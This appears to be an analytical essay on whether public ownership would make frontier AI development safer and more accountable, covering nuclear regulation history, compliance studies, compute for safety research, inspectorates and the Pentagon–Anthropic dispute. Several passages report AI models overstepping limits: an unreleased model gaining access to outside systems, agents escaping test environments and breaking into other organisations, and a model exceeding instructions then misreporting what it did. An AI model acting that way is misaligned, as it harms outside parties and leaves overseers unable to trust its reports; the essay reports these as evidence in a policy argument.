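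The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) took over the wartime bomb programme in 1947 and owned the country's weapons factories and nuclear laboratories. Between 1951 and 1962 the government exploded about 100 nuclear weapons above ground in Nevada, while the AEC assured people living downwind that they were in little danger. The AEC had no profit motive, but competition with the Soviet Union made it hurry. In 1990 Congress apologised and set up a fund for people who had later developed cancer.

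The AEC had a different problem with civilian reactors, which a 1954 law allowed companies to own. The law told the AEC both to encourage the industry and to regulate it. An official history published by the NRC, which later replaced the AEC as regulator, calls this a "statutory conflict of interest". By the 1960s, critics were calling the AEC's rules on radiation, reactor safety and plant siting too weak. In 1971 a federal court found that the AEC had not properly applied a new environmental law to reactor licences. At hearings in 1972 and 1973, engineers from the AEC's own laboratories disputed its assurances that emergency cooling systems would work.

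In October 1974, President Ford signed the law that broke up the AEC (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over regulation in January 1975. A separate agency took over research and weapons, and became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977.

This ended the conflict of interest for private reactors but not for the government's own sites. The Department of Energy still writes and enforces most of the nuclear safety rules at its laboratories and weapons plants. In 1988 Congress created an independent board to inspect the department's defence sites, but the board can only make recommendations. If the department ran a frontier AI project on similar terms, the officials who wanted the model would also decide whether it was safe.

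Governments can do dangerous work well. The US Navy has run reactors at sea since 1955 without a reactor accident, under a specialist office whose director serves for eight years and has authority over design, training and operation. The Soviet navy, also publicly owned, had several fatal reactor accidents. In these cases, the quality of management mattered more than public ownership.

Unlike most companies, public AI developers also have taxpayers and scientists who expect them to publish, which gives them a reason to release their models. The Apertus team put its whole model online, and nobody can recall a model once other people have copies. Releasing it was reasonable given its modest ability, but a public laboratory building more capable models would need its funders' permission to keep some results private.

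### Whether public bodies obey safety rules

If public ownership made managers more careful, publicly owned facilities should break fewer rules than private ones. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) tested this with American environmental records. It compared publicly and privately owned facilities of the same kind, covering 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned 11% of the power plants, 18% of the hospitals and 89% of the utilities.

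The two political scientists used regressions to separate the effect of ownership from the effects of past violations and penalties, facility size, local poverty and unemployment, and differences between states and years.

| Outcome | Public facilities compared with similar private ones |
|---|---|
| Power plants and hospitals breaking air rules | 9% more likely |
| Power plants and hospitals with high-priority air violations | 20% more likely |
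| Health violations by water utilities | 14% more |
| Monitoring and reporting violations by water utilities | 29% more |
| Air violators that received any sanction | 1% less likely (not statistically significant) |
| Air violators that were fined | 20% less likely |
| Water violators that faced formal enforcement | 3% less likely (not statistically significant) |

Konisky and Teodoro attribute the pattern to politics. A private firm can usually pass the cost of new equipment on to its customers, but a public manager has to persuade politicians to raise charges or taxes. Regulators also have less power over a public body, because a fine takes money from the public they are protecting, and they can't shut down the only water supplier in town.

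The differences are small in absolute terms. About 11% of the power plants and hospitals broke the air rules in a given year, so a 9% increase means roughly one more violator per hundred facilities. When Konisky and Teodoro added every other type of large polluter, the gap in compliance was no longer statistically significant. Public utilities may also take on harder jobs that private firms avoid, and the regressions can't fully correct for this. An earlier study of water systems by Scott Wallsten and Katrina Kosec concluded that ownership made little difference, although Konisky and Teodoro think its results broadly agree with theirs.

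Konisky warned against treating his findings as a simple case for privatisation, according to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015). He said privatisation can bring problems such as a loss of accountability, and that governments could instead give public bodies more help and stronger incentives to comply.

Most of the public facilities in the study belonged to local governments, and a power plant's risks are much better understood than a frontier model's. Still, the evidence does not support the idea that public owners are naturally more careful. The largest gap, in monitoring and reporting, is also the most relevant to AI, because an AI regulator would depend heavily on developers to test their models and report the results honestly.

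### The power to stop a training run

An owner can stop a project without proving in court that it is dangerous. The American government used a similar power in October 2014, after accidents with dangerous microbes at federal laboratories. It paused funding for new experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and lifted the pause three years later when it had rules for reviewing them. But the pause applied only to research the government paid for. Owning one AI cluster would likewise give a state no power over training runs on other clusters.

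Private owners can stop their own projects too, and OpenAI did so twice in 2026. In August it paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). An unreleased model had gained access to outside systems during internal cybersecurity tests, and the company wanted stronger safeguards before resuming.

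In September, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) reported that the tests showed the model could go beyond a user's instructions and then fail to give an accurate account of what it had done.

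These decisions are evidence that a company under commercial pressure will sometimes hold back, but weaker evidence that companies will do so whenever they should. OpenAI designed the tests, set the standard and judged the results, and outsiders can't tell how often a company had similar doubts and went ahead. The delay was also short, since OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A company might decide differently if holding back delayed it by a year.

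The companies seem to recognise this. The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic joined other industry leaders that September in calling for slower development. OpenAI also says it will press for international standards on when development should slow or stop. Rules that apply to everyone would let a cautious company wait without falling behind a less cautious one.

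Regulators can sometimes act when a company won't, though the European Union is still testing the limits of its powers. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic left their test environments. OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's broke into those of three organisations. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), the European Commission asked both companies for information in October and was preparing formal investigations that could open in December or January. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

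The EU's AI Act exempts research, so it may not cover the breaches, which happened during testing. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that they could still count as a failure to assess risks, but some lawyers doubt it. If the lawyers are right, the Act is weak at the stage when a model's abilities are least understood. A state that owned the cluster could step in then, because the experiments would be its own.

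A stricter law could do the same without any change of ownership. Belfield suggests that companies should at first have to submit a risk assessment before a very large training run, and later have to get a regulator's approval, as they already do for rocket launches and some biological experiments. Auditors could check data centres for unreported runs. Future chips might enforce the approval: they would not start a large job until several parties had each signed it with a cryptographic key, so any party could veto it. Nobody has yet built this into leading AI chips, and Belfield expects the research to take time.

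Ownership still gives the government better information, because its own staff can watch a training run every day, while a regulator sees mostly what the company reports. But a government that has spent $30 billion on a machine and promised voters a national model will have strong reasons not to stop a run. The power to stop one would be safer with someone outside the project who doesn't have to answer for its budget or schedule, just as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission is separate from the companies that build reactors.

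### Computing time for safety research

Safety research includes testing models for dangerous abilities, studying how they work internally, and training small models with deliberate flaws to learn how flaws arise. Juijn and colleagues argue that making advanced AI reliable is an unsolved scientific problem. They don't think Europe can leave it to foreign companies or solve it by regulation alone.

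Britain has gone furthest in giving safety researchers access to public computers. The UK AI Security Institute lists a budget of £66 million a year and priority access to public machines worth more than £1.5 billion. While planning Isambard-AI, the government expected it to change the kind of project the institute could take on, according to the trade association techUK (2024).

The clearest published example is the study of malicious training documents on Isambard-AI. The study's largest models had 13 billion parameters and were trained on 260 billion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, training one takes about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, or about 14,000 GPU-hours at 40% of an H100's full speed. That is only slightly more than a newcomer's grant. A tenth of Isambard-AI's yearly capacity could train more than 300 such models.

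Testing whether a finding holds for larger models takes far more computing power. Training one model the size of the larger Apertus took about six million GPU-hours, which is an eighth of what Isambard-AI can supply in a year and four times its largest open-access grant. A comparison usually needs several models. A larger public machine would help with these experiments, which are limited by a lack of computing power.

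With the newest commercial models, AISI is limited more by access than by computing power. A company like OpenAI normally keeps its models on servers it controls, so AISI can't copy one to Bristol and run it there, even if it has enough free chips. Chatham House, a London think tank, pointed out that a public safety laboratory would probably not control the most capable systems itself. It would need companies to share their models, training data and design details, and it would learn of problems late. AISI does test leading models before release, but mostly because the companies have agreed to it.

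The results of these tests also depend on computing. AISI found that standard tests limit how much computing an AI agent may use, and that raising the limit changes how capable the agent appears and how difficult a task it can complete. A tester with too little computing could therefore declare a model safe even though a user with more computing could do much more with it.

Public ownership of a frontier model would let safety researchers examine every version during training. This would solve the access problem only for that model, though, and public models have been well behind the leading commercial ones. Legally requiring companies to give approved researchers access would cover the models that matter most, at much lower cost. Chatham House compares this with the aerospace industry, where companies must share safety information. It also warns that researchers in a separate institution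 would be further from the engineers who build the models, and that every extra copy of a model could be stolen.

Some research on how models work internally doesn't need the latest models. Public machines suit this work well because existing open models are good enough for it and any university can check the results.

Computing time reserved for safety research would need protection from the rest of the project. In the late 1960s the AEC's head of reactor development spent most of his research money on a new kind of reactor, the breeder, and left much less than the AEC's own safety experts wanted for studying accidents in the reactors companies were already building. A director behind schedule on a national AI model would be similarly tempted to borrow the safety researchers' chips. A fixed share that only an outside body could reduce would make that harder.

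### Replacing competitors or adding another

The argument for a joint project is that developers with fewer competitors have less reason to cut corners. Belfield ranks three ways to develop advanced AI by seven qualities. Two of these are "non-adversarial", meaning that a project does not provoke a harmful race, and "peaceful", meaning that it does not risk violent conflict.

| Quality | Best | Middle | Worst |
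|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate, safe | Allied partnership | One government | Private companies |
| Secure against theft | One government | Allied partnership | Private companies |
| Non-adversarial, peaceful, hard to misuse | Allied partnership | Private companies | One government |
| Feasible | Private companies | One government | Allied partnership |

The rankings are Belfield's judgement, offered as a contribution to a debate. He supports a large state role, yet he ranks a purely national project below private companies on four of the seven qualities. He worries that one government with a powerful model could threaten other countries or undermine democracy at home. His argument supports a partnership of several states but gives little support to a takeover by one government.

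Belfield thinks allies would make the project safer because the United States would have to tell them about training runs, share evidence with them and keep most of them reasonably satisfied, or they could leave. This check is real but limited, because the US government would still make the decisions, and an ally that left would lose access to the model and probably not get its money back.

The security argument for public ownership is stronger. The research organisation RAND defined five levels of protection for AI models, and the top two are meant to withstand attacks by capable states. According to Belfield, no company in 2024 had reached the third level, which is meant to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. He doubts that companies will voluntarily adopt the strictest measures, because these measures would slow research and drive staff away. A government could impose them on its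 own project or legally require every company to adopt them.

The effect on safety depends largely on whether the joint project replaces other developers or joins them. Suppose each of five companies has a 2% chance of a serious accident in a given year, and the risks are independent. The chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.98^5, or 9.6%. If the joint project became a sixth developer with the same risk, the chance would rise to 11.4%. If it replaced all five, the chance would fall to 2%, so it could be more than four times as accident-prone as each company and still reduce the total risk. The 2% is only an illustration, and an accident at a single giant project might be worse.

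Belfield's partnership would replace private AI developers only in its fourth phase, when it would get new chips before anyone else. Until then it would be another competitor. The CERN for AI that Juijn and colleagues propose would never replace them, because it has no power over American or Chinese companies. It could improve safety only if its research found more reliable ways to build AI and other developers adopted them. Those developers could also use its discoveries just to build more powerful models.

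### A joint laboratory or an inspectorate

Some campaigners for an international treaty on AI think a joint laboratory is a distraction. They argue that a project that merged the leading companies and paused the race between them could make AI much safer, but that neither the companies nor their governments would agree to it. Europe might well build a new public laboratory, but it would be two or three generations behind the leading companies, which could ignore it. A centre that only studied safety could not make anyone use its findings.

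One proposal is for governments to agree first on "red lines" that no developer may cross. An inspectorate would then check compliance, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency verifies that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The argument assumes that enforcement and political will are scarcer than scientific knowledge.

The argument against public ownership is convincing for a laboratory that would spend years catching up, because it would add a competitor without constraining the others. The argument is less convincing for research, because inspectors need tests that reliably show when a model has crossed a red line. AISI's finding about computing limits shows how easily a test can mislead, since a model might stay within a red line when given an hour of computing but cross it when given a week. An inspectorate would therefore need its own experts and some public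 computing, though far less than a frontier machine provides.

The treaty can also be called unrealistic, because an inspectorate is useful only if it can enter data centres in the United States and China, and both governments regard advanced AI as important to their security. The campaigners also oversimplify the history. The IAEA opened in 1957, 11 years before countries began signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose limits it now checks. Its early staff learned how to carry out inspections under smaller agreements. Governments could similarly start with an AI inspectorate that a few countries invite in, without waiting for a global treaty.

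Belfield, who favours both institutions, thinks chips would make inspection practical. Each item on the international list of sensitive nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making advanced AI chips each depend on one to three companies. Countries that supply chips could refuse to sell to any country that did not accept inspection. This works only as long as training the most dangerous models requires very large clusters. If developers learn to train them on scattered or ordinary computers, inspectors will have much less to look for.

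An inspectorate would also cost much less than a joint laboratory. The IAEA's regular budget is a little over €400 million a year, whereas a CERN for AI that kept up with the frontier would cost its members about €6–7 billion. The two compete more for ministers' attention than for money. Belfield suggests that the inspectorate could also oversee the joint laboratory, which would avoid the AEC's mistake of combining development and oversight in one body.

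### The risk of a race between states

A public project could make AI more dangerous by turning competition between companies into competition between governments. Belfield argues that a rival state expecting to lose could accept American dominance, negotiate, or threaten to escalate through sanctions, cyberattacks or even military strikes. It might also start a crash programme and neglect safety to save time.

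Secrecy would make such a race worse. During the Cold War, American officials wrongly convinced themselves that the Soviet Union was ahead, first in bombers and then in missiles, and spent heavily to catch up. Belfield attributes these panics partly to secrecy, which kept outsiders from checking the claims. He recommends strong protection for whistleblowers and close scrutiny by legislatures and courts, though both are harder to provide at the kind of guarded site he proposes.

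His main reply to the worry is that an allied project would have a comfortable lead. The United States and its allies control most of the chip supply and have much of the talent, so they could take their time over testing. He adds that a rival would have less reason to fear a surprise attack from a group, since several governments and companies would find it hard to plan one in secret. The partners would also have to tell each other when large runs were happening and what the safety tests found, and they could share some of this with a rival as reassurance.

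However, a lead may not provide much time. The United States had the atomic bomb to itself for only four years, partly because Klaus Fuchs and other spies passed its designs to the Soviet Union. A rival might also see the lead as a reason to act before it grew. And governments could offer reassurance without building anything, by letting inspectors examine existing private data centres.

Another reply, which is partly true, is that a public project would change little because states are already racing through export controls and subsidies for their own companies. But a national project tends to continue as long as leaders believe a rival has one too, while companies can merge, fail or decide that a product isn't worth the cost.

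Government projects started out of fear of a rival can continue after that fear has gone. The United States began its atomic bomb programme because it feared Germany would build a bomb first. By late 1944, captured documents showed that Germany was nowhere near having one. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, left Los Alamos when he learned this, but almost all his colleagues stayed and the work went on. A government that starts an AI project because of a rival would need a reliable way to find out what the rival is doing, and should decide beforehand what it will do if the threat turns out to be small.

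## Whether public ownership would make AI development more accountable

People are accountable when they have a duty to explain their decisions to someone who can impose consequences. Publishing information is part of this, but a laboratory that posted all its plans online would still be unaccountable if its readers had no power to question its director or cut its budget. Managers of private companies already answer to shareholders and lenders. Supporters of public ownership want the people who build AI to answer to citizens, usually through a legislature.

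### The instruments that come with public ownership

An American public laboratory faces at least six kinds of scrutiny, and most democracies have something similar.

| Instrument | What it reveals | Who can use it | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget votes | Spending plans and progress so far | Legislators | Money that the executive refuses to spend |
| Auditors | Costs, delays and weak management | Legislators request audits, and anyone can read most of them | Auditors can only recommend changes |
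| Inspectors general | Fraud, waste and misuse of equipment | Anyone can send a tip, but the inspector chooses the cases | The president can dismiss inspectors |
| Freedom-of-information law | Existing documents | Anyone | Secrets, and many records that contractors own |
| Courts | Internal records and the official reasons for a decision | People and companies with a legal stake | Judges often defer on national security |
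| Lists of awards | Who got computing time, and how much | Anyone | What users actually ran |

The heaviest penalty a public project can face is a vote to end its funding. In February 1993 GAO, Congress's auditor, reported that the Super Collider was over budget and behind schedule, and that its managers had no working system for forecasting the final cost. That October the House voted by about two to one to stop the project. Legislators can also attach conditions to the money, but once a project is half built they have little choice except to keep paying or write off what they have spent.

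An audit can lead to a milder correction. In 2014 GAO reported that the estimated cost of America's share of ITER, the international fusion reactor, had grown by almost $3 billion, to about $4 billion, and that its completion date had slipped by 20 years. The Department of Energy had not set a firm budget for the work, largely because the international schedule was unreliable, so GAO recommended that the department push for a better schedule. ITER's council endorsed a new one in 2016, and in January 2017 the department set a budget of $2.5 billion for the first phase of the American work. GAO was only partly responsible for these changes, since an independent review had also criticised ITER's management. ITER has since abandoned the 2016 schedule.

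Inspectors general work inside government agencies and investigate individual wrongdoing. In 2014 the National Science Foundation's inspector general reported that a researcher had used more than $150,000 of supercomputer time at two universities to mine $8,000–10,000 in bitcoin. The universities cut off the researcher's access, and the government suspended the researcher from federal funding. Someone could similarly misuse time on an AI machine to train a private model.

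Freedom-of-information law can help expose what a government has hidden, but it can take years. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working with the atomic bomb programme injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium, mostly without their informed consent. Eileen Welsome, a reporter at the Albuquerque Tribune, came across the experiments in 1987 and used information requests, among other methods, to identify the patients. She published their names in November 1993. The Department of Energy then opened many of its records, and the government later compensated families, by which time nearly all the patients were dead.

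Courts can act while a decision can still be changed. Amazon sued in 2019 after the Pentagon awarded Microsoft a cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion, and a judge halted the work in February 2020 because the Pentagon had probably made a mistake in comparing the bids. The Pentagon cancelled the contract in 2021 and later split the work among four companies. Amazon could sue because it had bid for the contract and lost, but a citizen who only thought the government was buying the wrong computer could not have.

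Lists of awards are the easiest of these instruments to use. INCITE publishes each winning project's name, leader and node-hours. But the program's managers don't have to respond to a reader who dislikes the choices, so the list makes them accountable only if an auditor or legislator takes up the complaint.

### Classified work, contractors and vendors

Secrecy weakens nearly all these accountability tools. The public knows the price and speed of El Capitan, the weapons programme's supercomputer, but not the results of its classified work. Some members of Congress can see more, but they can't discuss it openly with voters or outside experts. Under the kind of security Belfield proposes, citizens would probably learn what a frontier AI project cost and perhaps how large it was, but not how the model behaved in its most worrying tests.

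Using a contractor also keeps some records from the public. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled that the Freedom of Information Act did not cover research data belonging to a federally funded private group, because the government had never held the data. The Department of Energy partly avoids this by listing in its laboratory contracts which records belong to the government. An AI project would need to put training logs and safety tests on that list before the work began.

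Private suppliers can also keep information from the public. The Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that the government can withhold business information that a company normally keeps private, at least when officials have promised to protect it, even if releasing it would do no serious harm. That could cover prices, chip faults and how time on a shared machine is divided. Dependence on one vendor also makes that vendor harder to penalize. A legislature can embarrass the company at a hearing, but the agency may still have to buy its next machine there.

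The most serious limit on public accountability is that an executive can ignore its legislature. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Department of Energy's, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice required by law. A judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone. In August 2025 GAO found that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had illegally withheld research money approved by Congress. GAO can sue to have such money released but has almost never done so.

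The executive can also acquire stakes in companies without a vote on each purchase. In 2025 the administration took a stake in Intel, partly by converting grants for chip factories into shares. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since offered the government 5% of its stock, worth about $42.6 billion, and describes the offer as a way to appease the president. Meyerson (2026) sees these stakes as an extension of presidential power, limited only by what Congress and the courts will tolerate. Congress can examine much less of a shareholding that a president negotiates privately than of a laboratory with its own line in the budget.

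### The genome project's ethics fund

The Human Genome Project tried to study the consequences of its work before they occurred. In 1988 James Watson, who led the NIH's part of the project, announced that some of its budget would pay for ethical, legal and social research. The NIH set aside 3% of its genome budget at first and later 5%, which Congress made the legal minimum in 1993. The Department of Energy, the smaller American partner, set aside about 3%.

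The fund paid for studies of privacy, genetic testing and discrimination, and for groups that turned the findings into recommendations. In 1995 one group urged lawmakers to stop health insurers from using genetic information against customers. Congress did so for most purposes in 2008, in a law that also covers employers but not life insurance. The change took 13 years, and patient groups had campaigned for it too. But lawmakers could draw on research that had described the problem before genetic tests were common.

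The fund did much less to hold the project itself to account. In 1992, a House committee complained that the fund had no reliable way of turning research into policy. The fund's main advisory group could advise the project's managers, who controlled its money, but could not demand answers from them. The group wanted more independence, and its chair, the lawyer Lori Andrews, resigned in 1996. The agencies soon replaced the group.

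For a frontier machine costing $32.3 billion over three years, 3–5% would be about $320–540 million a year, roughly four to six times the budget of the UK AI Security Institute. That would pay for a lot of research on jobs, surveillance or the misuse of models. For the money to make the project more accountable as well, the legislature would have to give it to a body that the project's director could not dissolve, and require the director to reply to that body's findings.

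### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The clearest recent conflict over who controls an AI model was between a private company, Anthropic, and one of its customers, the US government. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

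That autumn the department asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that surveillance law did not anticipate what AI could do. Both restrictions were only contract terms, and Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude or switch it off.

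On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Amodei three days to accept the department's terms. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would declare it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government work. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for directing industry, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. He was threatening to treat the company as both essential and a danger to national security.

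Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on 3 March. The next morning, the official whose memo had justified the designation was still negotiating the contract with Amodei and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

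The department had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company on nearly all its claims. The law in her case covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage a national security system. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had a back door into Claude, and had conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than other AI models whose workings are hard to inspect. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust a company that had criticised it in the press. Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She added that the department was free to choose another supplier. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal.

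The federal appeals court in Washington took the opposite view on 25 September, ruling two to one in a case under a 2018 law on supply-chain security. The majority found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems was a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* summarises the opinion as holding that weighing the risks of new technology was the secretary's job. The majority also attributed the designation to Anthropic's refusal of contract terms rather than its speech, according to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

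The two rulings concern different laws, so both can stand. Under them, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them, but it can't impose a total ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the appeals court for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic asked all the court's judges to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse expects them to agree, because the court has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, 2026).

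### Whether a supplier should be able to refuse

One reading of the dispute is that elected governments should decide how to fight wars. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues more carefully. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but not that it should keep control over lawful uses of a product the military depends on. This is a serious democratic argument because voters can remove a president but not Amodei, and Anthropic could drop its restrictions at any time without asking anyone.

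According to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), Anthropic's lawyer replied that a dissatisfied government can simply not buy the model. The company's "veto" was weak. Hegseth told Amodei that other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. The argument for elected control justifies choosing one of those suppliers, but it does much less to justify trying to cut Anthropic off from every company that sells to the military.

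The other reading is that a supplier's refusal is a useful check on the state. Employees of OpenAI and Google, retired senior officers and 149 former judges filed supporting briefs in the D.C. Circuit case *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Anthropic's refusal started a public argument, although it did not stop the military from using AI for either purpose. The lawsuit then revealed private emails and the four-page memo that was the government's whole written justification. If the department had owned the model, there would have been no contract to argue over and probably no lawsuit.

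People inside a public laboratory can object too, but at greater risk. In 1949 a committee of scientists led by J. Robert Oppenheimer advised the Atomic Energy Commission, which owned the weapons laboratories, not to rush to build a hydrogen bomb. Truman overruled them. In 1954 the commission revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance, partly because of this advice. The Department of Energy did not cancel that decision until 2022. Civil servants also have less legal protection than Anthropic had. The Supreme Court ruled in 2006 that the First Amendment does not protect what public employees say as part of their official duties.

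Public ownership would therefore remove the check that a company's terms of service place on the Pentagon, though that check is not a strong one. A law limiting autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance would be stronger, since it would bind the Pentagon whichever model it used. The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is its own directive, which the defense secretary can rewrite.

### Democratic control and concentrated power

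Schneier and Sanders think public ownership would improve on the oversight AI companies have now, which comes mostly from investors. Congress could question the people running the laboratories and limit training runs to those whose public benefit justified their cost. It could also require the laboratories to use properly licensed data and refuse money from advertisers. Senator Bernie Sanders, in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, objects that a handful of billionaires are shaping the technology with almost no democratic input.

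In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) argues that outsiders can't see into the laboratories, so they can't tell whether warnings of disaster are sincere or a sales technique. He is angry about a bill Anthropic is promoting that would let regulators block a model only if it might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. California already uses the same figures to define catastrophic risk, and other laws still apply to smaller harms. But his underlying complaint is fair, because a company that helps write its own rules has some control over what it is held accountable for.

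Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, calls ownership a question of sovereignty. He would use the Defense Production Act to take ownership without paying the current owners. The law is against him, because the Constitution requires compensation when the government takes property, and in 1952 the Supreme Court stopped Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War because Congress had not authorised it. Hegseth also threatened to use the Act to remove Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Ackerman worries about AI becoming part of the security state, yet using the Act would give that state more power over AI.

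The best reply to Schneier and Sanders is that "democratic control" in practice means control by whoever holds office. Some readers of Schneier's blog said they would not trust the present administration with the job. Supporters of public ownership have similar worries. Jacobin's *Don't Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* (2026) warns that public ownership is "no guarantee of democracy". Schneier and Sanders partly answer this objection by proposing local or regional owners for the computing side, which would keep it out of a president's direct control. But the research laboratories would still be federal agencies, and Congress would have to defend their independence.

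In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, Adam Thierer argues that state ownership of AI companies would politicise decisions about what models may output, and that officials could penalise ideas they disliked. He quotes OECD findings that political interference in state-owned companies blurs responsibility and weakens accountability. He also cites the special share in U.S. Steel that the Trump administration used to keep an unprofitable Illinois plant open. That decision shows how easily a small legal right can become control over a company's business, though it may have pleased local voters.

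Thierer's examples also weaken his case for private ownership. He describes the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission threatening to revoke broadcasters' licences over their coverage of a war. Those broadcasters were private companies, and so was Anthropic. A government can pressure a company through licences, contracts or prosecutions without owning any of it. Thierer could answer that private companies at least have their own money and lawyers, and that Anthropic used both.

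His argument is strongest against a state monopoly, or against the state owning large stakes in all the leading companies, because people who distrusted the official model would have no alternative. It is much weaker against a public option like Apertus, which adds a model to the market. A public cluster open to many researchers could spread power by letting people outside the big companies test and criticise those companies' work.

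### What disclosure rules could require of private companies

A legislature can demand explanations from private AI developers without buying the companies. California did so in SB 53, the same 2025 law that proposed the CalCompute cluster. The largest developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. They must generally tell the state about serious safety incidents within 15 days. The law also protects some employees who report dangers, and it allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. A false statement could also bring lawsuits and bad publicity.

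| Subject | Public ownership | Disclosure rules |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Only the public project | Every developer above a set size |
| Costs and contracts | Budget papers and audits, apart from trade secrets | Company-wide accounts if its shares trade publicly |
| Who uses the machines | Lists of awards | Usually nothing, because customer lists are private |
| Safety tests | Potentially everything, unless classified | Summaries, or full results if the law gives a regulator access |
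| Military use | Mostly secret | Mostly secret |

Public ownership reveals more about money and access, while disclosure rules cover more of the models that people use. Neither gives citizens much information about military use, which only a legislature with access to secrets can question. Openness about the model itself depends more on the developer's choices than on ownership. Information about training data is available for both Apertus, which is public, and OLMo, which is private.

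The main weakness of disclosure is that companies write their own reports. Independent auditors could check these reports, as accountants check financial statements. SB 1047, an earlier California bill, would have required yearly audits of the largest developers, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024, and SB 53 has no such requirement. An auditor may also be reluctant to criticise a company that chooses and pays it. American accounting had this problem until the Enron scandal, after which Congress created a board to inspect auditors. An AI law could create a similar board, or let the regulator pick the auditor and charge the company.

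Nationalising a company could reduce what it has to disclose. States generally can't regulate the federal government's own operations without permission from Congress, so a federal laboratory that took over OpenAI's work would probably fall outside California's law. Congress would vote on the laboratory's budget and an inspector general would oversee it, but the law's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents would not apply. Congress could prevent this by writing the same reporting duties and outside audits into the law that created the laboratory.
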